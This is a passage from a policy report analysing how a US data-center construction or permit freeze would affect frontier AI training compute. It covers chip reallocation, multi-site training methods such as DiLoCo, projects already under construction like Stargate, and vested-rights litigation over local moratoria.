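A developer can also take over another company's chips. In a May 2026 deal, Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its Colossus 2 site. The yearly price could reach twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, or slightly more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini 2026) reports that by October the two companies had signed a series of deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

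Colossus 1 equaled a quarter of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 and half of SpaceXAI's. Its transfer shows that a site built to train one company's models can go to a direct competitor. The deal left the two developers' combined compute unchanged, but a cap on frontier training has to limit the largest run, whose size depends on how much compute the best-equipped developer has. Moving chips from a lagging developer to a leading one can raise that maximum even when total compute stays the same.

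There would probably be few such transfers under a freeze. SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it was also expanding Colossus 2 to a planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents. With construction halted, a company that rented out a site could not build a replacement, so it would presumably ask for more money or refuse. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic used the extra chips for larger training runs, and the company was short of capacity for its customers too.

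Short-notice capacity is also expensive. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, but $1.72 in the third, according to the investment-research site Sacra. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute.

Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and it would not have had to rent any others. If it had given all of them to DeepMind for one 90-day run, that run would have used 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic by the equation, more than twice the result for OpenAI's fleet. But Google would have had to cut off its cloud customers, including Anthropic, and the systems behind its own products.

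### Inference pays for the chips

A developer that moved all its chips to training could no longer serve customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Less than a third of its compute in the first half of the year served customers. Moving that share to research would have increased research compute by at most half and eliminated nearly all of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so the same step would have doubled its research compute.

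Anthropic has enough cash to switch off its service for a few months. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That would cover more than five years of compute at its second-quarter rate of spending, even without any sales. The danger is that customers would move to competitors during a 90-day shutdown and not come back. They can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to honor its compute contracts (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

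Some inference chips are also outside the developer's control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and this work used roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic may not be able to switch those chips to research.

The pressure to use chips for inference is growing because demand for model output appears to be rising faster than the supply of chips. Demand is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, as has an estimate for all providers together. It also models how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran the same large open model, and finds that this capacity was growing only 3.4-fold a year.

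The levels of capacity and demand are much less certain than their growth rates. For late 2025, the same analysis put capacity at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, depending mostly on how much text the model had to read for each request, and demand at 200 million to 4 billion. These ranges overlap, so it is unclear from them whether there was already a shortage. No one outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's demand are, either, and a token from a small model takes far less compute than one from a large model.

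Prices and rationing are better evidence that chips are scarce. The hourly price of renting GPUs rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their session limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora while weekly users of its coding assistant reached four million. OpenAI can evidently drop one use of its chips when another becomes more valuable. Here the more valuable use seems to have been coding for customers.

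A freeze would increase the competition between training and inference for compute. If demand kept growing while supply did not, customers would bid up the price of each chip-hour, and every hour of training would cost the developer more in lost sales. This is a good argument that developers would shift much less compute to training than they theoretically could, and might even shift compute from training to inference.

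But customers pay for the best models, and a developer that let its training stagnate could lose them anyway. Anthropic's spending is the best evidence of how a company handles this choice. In the first half of 2026, it still put most of its compute into research even though demand was straining its capacity. Inference is therefore unlikely to crowd out training altogether, though prices under a long freeze could rise well beyond anything Anthropic faced.

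### Experiments and contracts

Research compute is an easier source of chips because diverting it doesn't reduce immediate revenue, but doing so lowers the quality of the model. Developers use small runs to find out which data, model designs and training methods work before they commit months of chip time to a large one. A developer that skipped this work might use five times the compute on a run and get a model little better than one from a smaller, well-prepared run. It would also stop producing the algorithmic improvements that matter most when hardware is scarce.

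Companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by copying what others have found. Denain and Wu therefore expected them to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from. A developer at the frontier has nobody ahead of it to copy, so it can save little compute this way.

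Once a developer has settled on a method, it could still suspend most other research for 90 days and resume afterwards. This would delay its next model, which may be acceptable if a freeze has made large runs rare. Even then, the training run would leave out some chips. Anthropic's fleet includes chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and although its software can assign different jobs to each kind, training one model on all of them at once is much harder.

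Contracts do little to stop a frontier developer from changing how it uses chips it already rents, but they make it harder to take over chips promised to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent from cloud companies that have also promised capacity to thousands of other customers. To get that capacity, a developer would have to wait for those customers' contracts to end or pay the customers to give them up.

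Many of Anthropic's contracts are for future capacity. It has committed $417 billion to deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity from 2028 on. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that leases worth $321.4 billion had not begun by June 30. Under a stop-work freeze, a lease on an unfinished American building would supply no chips.

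The companies that own the chips also compete with the labs that rent them. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". During a long freeze, Google could let Anthropic's contracts run out and give the chips to DeepMind. Anthropic's training runs would then shrink while Google's grew, so a freeze could change which company trains the largest model without stopping that model from getting larger.

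### How large a gain is plausible

How much compute a developer could shift to frontier training depends mostly on how much it is willing to give up. The table shows three levels of sacrifice for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which was split evenly between research and inference. The last column compares each 8-bit result with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and converts the gain into months of growth at the fivefold trend.

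| Chips assigned to one 90-day run | H100-equivalents | FLOP, 16-bit | FLOP, 8-bit | Growth gained, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of research compute | 0.43 million | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.3-fold, or 6 months |
| All research compute | 0.85 million | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6-fold, or 11 months |
| Whole fleet | 1.7 million | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 9.2 × 10²⁷ | 9.2-fold, or 16 months |

The top row is the most realistic for a company that wants to keep its customers and its research program. It requires no more than GPT-4.5 may have taken from OpenAI's fleet in 2024. The middle row would mean stopping all other research for three months, which a developer might do once for an especially important model. The bottom row is best treated as an upper limit.

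Developers could add to any of these by renting chips from other companies. Another deal the size of Colossus 1 would have given OpenAI about 18 percent more chips at the end of 2025. If all the extra chips went to the training run, they would provide just over a month of trend growth. A developer could conceivably take over more, since there are 10 million H100-equivalents outside the five developers, but each time it would have to outbid a business that already depends on the chips.

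Reallocation is most useful at the start of a freeze, because a developer can reassign its own chips within days. But if training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, a developer using its whole fleet for training would still fall behind that trend before the middle of the second year.

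## Training one model across several data centers

The figures for OpenAI's whole fleet apply only if one training run can use chips at many sites. If every run had to stay at one site, a developer's largest site would set the limit. At the end of 2025, the largest known site that OpenAI used was Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta. It had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a fifth of OpenAI's fleet, and Microsoft used the site too. A 90-day run there could have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 9.2 × 10²⁷ for the whole fleet. A construction freeze would therefore limit training much sooner if each run had to stay at one site.

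### The record site

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The estimate rests on about ten data points. When the researchers varied these within their margins of error, most results for annual growth fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Computing capacity has grown faster than electrical power because newer chips do more work per watt.

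Colossus 1 was the largest site in September 2024, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site (used by Anthropic), Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus each later became the largest. Colossus 2 is the largest now, with an estimated 1.5 million. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than that before the second half of 2027. It projected that Goodnight, a site for Google DeepMind, would reach 2.0 million in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids 3.5 million that November, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. All three are unfinished, so Colossus 2 would probably remain the largest site throughout a stop-work freeze.

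So far, the size of the largest site has probably not limited the largest training run. The high estimate for Claude Mythos assumes about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 could hold seven such runs at once. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends held. Cedar Rapids is due to be the first single site to reach that size. Developers therefore have a reason to link their sites even without a freeze.

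Google has the most to gain from training one model across several data centers. By June 10, 2026, the 13 running Google sites in Epoch AI's data had a combined 1.7 million H100-equivalents or so, more than twice as many as the largest single site at the time. The largest of the 13, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had 310,000.

### Why distance slows training

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different slices of the data. After each batch, every group has its own gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) that would improve its predictions. The groups average their gradients, and all of them make the same change before the next batch begins. Without this exchange, the copies would become different models. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business,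 explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that any slow link holds up the whole job while the other chips sit idle.

Distance adds little delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fiber, while each batch in a very large training run may take several seconds.

Bandwidth is the harder problem, because a gradient contains one number for every parameter. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, the gradient is 4 terabytes. Sending it over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take almost an hour, and a long training run may make more than a million updates. Developers also split a model's layers, and even single calculations, among chips. These methods require much more frequent exchanges, so developers usually use them only within one site.

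### Dedicated fiber between campuses

One remedy is to keep the exchange after every batch and build a network fast enough to carry it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a deliberately extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites, connected by 4,800 km of fiber, are next to gas power plants that each have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity.

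The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Extrapolating from published research, Epoch AI estimates that batches could grow to about 1.1 billion tokens before larger ones became wasteful. At that size, the run would need 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to process a batch about every 4.8 seconds. For the exchange between sites to add no more than 5 percent to that time, it must take less than a quarter of a second.

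Delay uses only 24 milliseconds of that. To send the gradient in the remaining time, each pair of neighboring sites needs a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. A model with 2 trillion parameters, updated at the same rate, would need one thirty-sixth of that bandwidth.

Epoch AI estimates that even the 6-petabit network would cost only $410 million, with $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, not counting the chips. The training run would take at most five days longer than at a single site, and the delay would be shorter if the sites could send one gradient while computing the next.

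This design is theoretical, and it leaves out some practical problems. More links mean more failures, and getting permits to lay fiber across many states takes time. The example also assumes new data centers, which a freeze would forbid. A developer using existing sites would need to add only the network. The Sanders bill does not appear to stop anyone from laying cable between campuses, but installing new switches inside a data center could count as "upgrading" under the broad reading of that word. In that case, links that a developer already had would be more valuable.

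### Merging updates only occasionally

The other remedy is to communicate less. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
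4. The system averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. The sites start again from the new version.

If the sites merge every 24 steps, they send a twenty-fourth as much data. But they send it all at once, so the link still has to handle a large burst. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into parts and sends them in turn while the chips keep computing.

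Both methods still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this wait. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can catch up later. In the paper's simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained at eight data centers with one-second steps, ordinary training needed 183 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep the chips computing 90 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.0 gigabits per second, or 0.75 if the sites rounded each number they sent to 4 bits.

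It is still unclear whether a model trained this way is as good as one trained ordinarily. Douillard and colleagues trained 5-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, using either Decoupled DiLoCo or ordinary training. Decoupled DiLoCo models averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Results were also close at 9 billion parameters, the largest size at which they compared quality.

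These models are tiny by frontier standards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the 5-billion-parameter run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, around one thirty-thousandth of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. A loss in quality too small to detect at that size could grow or shrink with scale. In a series of runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly worse than ordinary training on a small amount of data and slightly better on 50 times as much, which is encouraging. But it did somewhat worse when the researchers split the chips into 16 groups instead of eight, which matters to a developer with many small sites.

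In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker, Nedelkoski and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies mostly compared how well models predict text and neglected their performance on tasks after further training. Douillard and colleagues report that the variant of DiLoCo in that paper did worse than ordinary training, and then tested their own 5-billion-parameter models after further training. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored higher than the ordinarily trained one in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and lower in general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4). Differences this large in both directions suggest that the tests are too noisy to rule out a modest loss in performance.

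If the method works at frontier scale, ordinary long-distance fiber should be enough. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over 1,000 km of fiber. On a small task, the sites needed only 5 bits per parameter and could miss 2 percent of the merging rounds. At that precision, one of the dozens of wavelengths a fiber carries could send about 158 billion values per second. An update for a 2-trillion-parameter model would take about 13 seconds, and sites that merged every 24 5-second steps would have two minutes to send it. But Reddy measured the 5-bit requirement on a network with 22,000 parameters, and the precision a large language model needs late in training is still unknown.

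### What developers have shown

Public demonstrations cover either long distances or frontier-scale hardware, and none reports results for both.

| Developer | Model | Sites | Distance | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2025 | 340 billion parameters | 2 | About 1,000 km | Under 4 percent |
| Google, 2026 (Decoupled DiLoCo) | 12 billion parameters | 4 US regions | Not published | Close to none |
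| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Size not published | Several buildings | Nearby | Not published |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | Not published | 2 so far | About 1,100 km | Not published |

The NVIDIA test is the best evidence that training across data centers can work with updates exchanged after every batch. NVIDIA added support for training across data centers to its software in early 2025, and the two-site run kept more than 96 percent of its normal speed, according to Aigazine. This is consistent with Epoch AI's calculation, although two sites are much easier to coordinate than 23.

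Google's test used far less bandwidth, with the regions connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can supply (Douillard, 2026). *Decoupled DiLoCo* also reports that training ran more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved the bandwidth that conventional training would need. A fairer comparison is with Decoupled DiLoCo at a single site, which ran at about the same speed as it did across regions.

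Google has also trained commercial models across multiple buildings. Epoch AI notes that it trained Gemini 2.5 this way, with updates after every batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Google also used multiple data centers to train the first Gemini model, but has not disclosed how many or how far apart they were.

Microsoft's network is the largest commitment to training over long distances. It connects Fairwater Atlanta to a sister campus in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for it, some of it bought years earlier for other purposes. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also reaches the company's older AI supercomputers. Russinovich argues that training now needs several data centers, and the company chose distant sites for their available land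 and power. Microsoft has not named a model trained across both campuses or published the efficiency of such a run. In June 2026, Epoch AI still described training across campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale.

### Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges

The problem of exchanging gradients is most severe in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model makes many attempts at problems such as proofs or programming tasks. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts.

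Each attempt is independent of the others, so a site can generate thousands with its own copy of the model and send only the text and scores to a central site, which calculates the updates. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so 100 million attempts would take up as much space as one 4-terabyte gradient from a 2-trillion-parameter model. Sites that generate attempts don't need to be large. Any site with enough chips to run the model can contribute, including one built to serve customers.

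The remaining traffic consists of updated copies of the model, which the central site sends to the generating sites from time to time. If a site's copy is too old, its attempts contain mistakes that the current model no longer makes, so the current model learns less from them. But a copy that is a few updates behind is usually good enough, so the sites don't have to wait for one another after every batch. The central site still needs fast connections among its own chips.

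Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt training run to go to generating synthetic data and to the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. It modeled pure pretraining as the worst case. The more of a run's compute goes to reinforcement learning, the less the size of any one site matters.

### How far smaller sites can replace a new large one

Linking sites lets a developer use more of its existing chips for a single run, and the gain depends on how widely those chips are spread. SpaceX would gain little, since most of its capacity is at Colossus 2. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was almost five times as large as its biggest site, a gap equal to about 11 months of growth at the fivefold annual trend. The most realistic option for OpenAI, a run on half of its research compute, would have needed 430,000 H100-equivalents, only slightly more than Fairwater Atlanta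 had. The larger options would have required several sites.

By late 2026, a few campuses together could match the computing power of a single site that does not yet exist. Epoch AI's June estimates and projections put Fairwater Atlanta at 740,000 H100-equivalents, Fairwater Wisconsin at 450,000 and OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, at 1.0 million by November. The total would be about 2.2 million, more than Colossus 2 has now and slightly more than Goodnight is due to have in October 2027. To use all three, OpenAI would need Microsoft's share of the Fairwater sites and a fast connection to Abilene, which Oracle owns. It would then be reasonable to assume a loss of about 5 percent from splitting the training, based on the NVIDIA test and Epoch AI's design.

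A dozen or more smaller sites would be a less certain substitute. They often have different generations of chips, and few have fiber fast enough to exchange updates after every batch, so pretraining across them would probably depend on DiLoCo or a similar method. Decoupled DiLoCo can combine chips of different speeds, but it has been tested only on small models. For now, such sites are a safer choice for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

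Computers outside the industry probably could not fill the gap. Volunteers and startups already train models over the ordinary internet, and the computing power used in these training runs is growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI considers it unlikely that they will gather enough to train a frontier model this decade.

Multi-site training also makes the size thresholds in permit freezes more important. Under New York's order, a developer could still build many data centers just below 50 MW and link them for a single training run, though this would be slow and expensive. The federal bill's use test would mostly prevent this.

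## Projects already permitted or under construction

Several of the campuses that developers could link are still under construction. The federal bill would stop work on them, but New York's order and the proposals that refer only to new data centers would let at least some of them open. The amount of capacity exempted this way depends on how far along the country's projects are.

### Announced, permitted, under construction, running

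No single count covers US projects at every stage. *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* (Connelly, 2026) gives totals from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie for announced projects and for those past permitting. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports a count of what is under construction by the research firm BloombergNEF. *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (S&P Global, 2026) estimates how much power the grid supplies to operating sites. All three cover data centers of every kind, not only those for AI.

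| Stage | US capacity | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 331 GW | First quarter of 2026 | Connelly |
| Past permitting | About 106 GW | First quarter of 2026 | Connelly |
| Under construction | 15.9 GW of IT power | End of September 2025 | Arnold |
| Running | About 64 GW, including crypto mines | 2025 | S&P Global |

With cooling and other overhead, the sites under construction would need about 19 to 24 GW, so announced capacity was roughly 15 times the capacity under construction. The true ratio is probably a little lower, because the construction count is six months older than the count of announced capacity and builders have broken ground on more sites since. Connelly classes 43 percent of the announced capacity as "under active development", but much of that must still be in planning, since it exceeds the capacity that has cleared permitting.

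About 106 GW of US data-center projects are past permitting, and some 20 GW of that is under construction. A permit freeze would let the rest go ahead, while a freeze on new starts would stop it. According to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), the US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data-center demand in a year. At that pace, connecting the sites under construction would take about two years, and connecting all the permitted ones about ten. Even if half the permitted projects failed, a permit freeze would leave builders with around five years of work. It could still block particular sites, but for years it would hardly limit the national total.

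The capacity under construction is large compared with the AI computing power that already exists. BloombergNEF expects AI to account for more than half of US data-center capacity. If AI sites make up half of the 15.9 GW under construction, they could hold about 10 million H100-equivalents with the chips OpenAI uses in Abilene, or about 21 million with the newer chips planned for its next Texas campus. About 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

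### How satellites and permits reveal progress

Companies can announce data centers long before they build them, so Epoch AI's data-center hub relies on physical evidence where it can. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images, then track each one. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, available roughly every three days, show when a builder clears land and puts on a roof. Sharper commercial images show cooling fans, which the researchers count to estimate a site's power.

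At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implied almost exactly the same figure. An early estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was badly wrong, at 1.5 GW for a single building, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. They now expect 80 percent of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

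Permits can reveal planned buildings that are not yet visible from above. Data centers need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often name the owner and show how many buildings will follow. If the researchers have only a picture of a finished roof, they assume the building will start running 150 days later, provided its cooling and power equipment is in place by then.

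The hub covers 99 sites worldwide with 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the hub included 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. If the missing sites use about as much power per unit of compute, and three-quarters of the total is in the United States, the country has around 26 GW of running AI capacity. The uncertainty about coverage alone widens that estimate to 15 to 39 GW.

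The hub omits many sites under 100 MW, which matters little for the largest training runs. It includes unfinished sites only if construction has begun and completion looks likely, so its projections roughly list the large projects that a freeze on new starts would exempt. Those projects include Goodnight, Cedar Rapids and Hyperion, so the record for the largest single site could keep rising into 2028 under such a freeze.

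### From ground-breaking to a gigawatt

Epoch AI measures build times from the first visible land clearing or construction to when a campus can draw 1 GW, including cooling. Among the large US sites it was tracking in late 2025, build times ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, counting projected dates for unfinished sites.

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, falls in the middle of that range. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to the end of May 2024. The first building was running 16 months later, and the campus passed 1 GW around the start of November 2026, 29 months after clearing began.

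Preparation before ground-breaking usually takes longer than construction. BloombergNEF finds that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spend about 3 years on preparation and 2.3 on construction, while other developers spend 5.7 and 2.7. A permit freeze stops projects near the end of preparation, so most of the large sites it blocks would not have opened for at least another two years. A one-year freeze would therefore end before it affected computing power.

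### Stargate as a test case

Stargate is a $500 billion program of data centers for OpenAI, with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found 0.3 GW running in Abilene, six more US sites under construction, and over 9 GW of planned capacity by 2029. The article first reported 0.6 GW running because it counted two more buildings that looked complete from above. Epoch AI lowered the figure after a post by Oracle implied that those buildings were not yet in use.

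Abilene has since grown fourfold. Oracle reported in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1.

The other sites have made less progress. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* found no computers running at either site in July. Oracle has told investors to expect delivery at the New Mexico site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, expect no power there until 2029. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-center forecasts.

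| Site | Planned power | Construction began | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Spring 2024 | All eight buildings running, November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Summer 2025 | First building expected August 2027, tenth in November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | First power expected in 2029 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Summer 2025 | Nothing running, July 2026 |
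| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Foundation work, February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Foundation work, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Some land cleared, February 2026 |

If a stop-work freeze had begun in December 2026, OpenAI would have kept the 1.2 GW in Abilene and lost more than 8 GW at the other sites for as long as the freeze lasted. The lost capacity would have held about 16 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the roughly 7 million that forecasts implied for OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2026.

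A freeze on new construction starts could leave nearly all of Stargate untouched, because builders have broken ground at every site. Lordstown might not be exempt, since clearing land may not count as construction. In that case, Stargate would more than triple OpenAI's fleet by 2029 without any new sites. That is substantial growth, though far slower than fivefold a year.

The effect of a freeze on new starts depends on whether the law treats a campus as one project or each building as a separate project. Shackelford will have ten buildings with 1,400 MW of IT power. In April 2026, steel frames were going up on three of them, which account for 420 MW. A freeze that began then would have let the whole campus continue if it counted as one project, but would have stopped the other seven buildings, with 70 percent of the planned IT power, if each building counted separately.

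A change of owner makes it even harder to distinguish an existing project from a new one. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the adjoining 900 MW site. A regulator could treat that site as a later phase of the original campus or as a new project. Sponsors who want to exempt only work in progress would need to define a project by its buildings or permits rather than by its site boundary.

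The effect of a permit freeze on a campus depends on which permits it already has. One air-permit application for Abilene covered only the first two of the eight buildings, so a developer may still need approvals for later phases after the first ones open. The New Mexico site had foundations in the ground but still lacked a route for its gas pipeline. A New York Senate bill of February 2026 would have left existing permits in force but paused any further permits that an unfinished data center needed, World Construction Network reported.

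### When a project has a right to continue

Even if a freeze has no exemption for work in progress, a developer can claim a vested right to finish a project under the rules that applied when the developer committed to it. The developer usually must show that it had a valid approval and then spent substantial money in good faith because of that approval. States differ on which approvals count and how much spending is enough.

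North Carolina includes this test in its law on local moratoria, and a dispute in Chatham County concerns how early the protection can begin. The county adopted a one-year moratorium on February 11, 2026. A land developer, Eco TIP West, had been preparing a 750 MW site there for data processing and cryptocurrency mining. The county refused to exempt the project, and the company sued. The company's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the county confirmed in writing in October 2025 that zoning already allowed a data center on the land. It also lists invoices for $11.3 million of work and permits dating to 2022 for demolition, grading, and water and sewer lines.

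A state judge exempted the company's project from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The $11.3 million was less than 1 percent of the $2 billion that the head of the county's development corporation expected a data center to bring in. The county had not yet reviewed the site plan, and the utility did not expect to supply power until sometime between 2028 and 2030. If other courts rule similarly, an exemption for vested projects could cover many sites where satellite images would show no construction.

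Other developers have lost because they lacked a firm enough claim. The UNC School of Government describes an earlier North Carolina case about utility service, in which a court held that a preliminary plat (an early map of a planned subdivision) did not create a vested right. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge to a data-center moratorium, partly because the suit was inconsistent about what property interest the developer had, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge allowed the developer to refile.

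The dispute in Hill County, Texas, was mainly about the county's powers. In May 2026, its commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a moratorium of up to a year. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued in federal court for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties have only the powers that state law gives them and that the moratorium had made its purchase rights worthless. Within weeks, the commissioners voted unanimously to replace the moratorium with a checklist for developers (The Texas Tribune, 2026). K&L Gates, a law firm that advises on such projects, warns in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the checklist could still slow construction or make it more expensive. The case shows the financial risk a lawsuit can pose to a small county, but it doesn't establish what the law protects, because no court ruled on the moratorium.

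The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to stop a moratorium. Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected a proposed moratorium after its attorney raised the risk of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Developers can also sue over obstruction when there is no formal ban. One developer in Southern California brought a federal civil-rights case accusing local officials of bad faith, according to the law firm Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*.

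A freeze passed by Congress would be harder to escape. Congress doesn't need a state legislature's permission, and a federal act would override state laws on vested rights. Developers could still claim that the freeze took their property in violation of the Constitution, but the usual remedy for a taking is money. A temporary halt also makes for a weak claim. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer with a half-finished building and chips on order would have a better case than those landowners, and the potential cost of compensation might persuade Congress to add an exemption.

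### The rush to start early

A freeze that exempts projects already begun gives developers a reason to begin as many as they can before it takes effect. In one small example, Chatham County commissioners scheduled their moratorium hearing three weeks in advance. Eco TIP West submitted its site plan at 3:09 p.m. on the day of the hearing, and the commissioners adopted the moratorium later that day. The company then argued that its pending application entitled it to the old rules. It says county staff had told it to submit the plan, so the timing may not have been purely tactical.

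Evidence of a rush to break ground is weaker than evidence of a rush to file papers. Construction Dive (2026) found that the number of planned US projects in one database rose 203 percent between March and August 2026, while states were debating moratoria. But the number of operating projects in the same database rose 124 percent. The number of operating data centers cannot have more than doubled in five months, so much of the increase must come from existing sites that were newly added to the database.

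Connelly's figures are more suggestive. Developers announced 36 GW of new capacity in the first quarter of 2026, 19 percent less than in the previous quarter, and concentrated on moving existing projects forward. Worry about a freeze could explain this, but so could scarce grid connections, and Connelly cites both regulation and the grid.

Companies would have far more warning of a federal bill than they had in Chatham County, since the bill would have to pass both chambers of Congress and survive a likely veto. In that time, a company could clear land and pour foundations for every building on a campus at a small fraction of the final cost. Lawmakers can make it harder to qualify this way by setting the cutoff in the past or by requiring more than site preparation. New York's cutoff for completed applications was the day the governor signed the order, which left no time to react.

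Rushing to start projects before a freeze would mostly increase the number that could continue during it. It would not bring computing power online much sooner, because a data center cannot run without transformers, switchgear and generators. These often take 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive, an engineering director at the data-center developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive.

### Projects that would fail anyway

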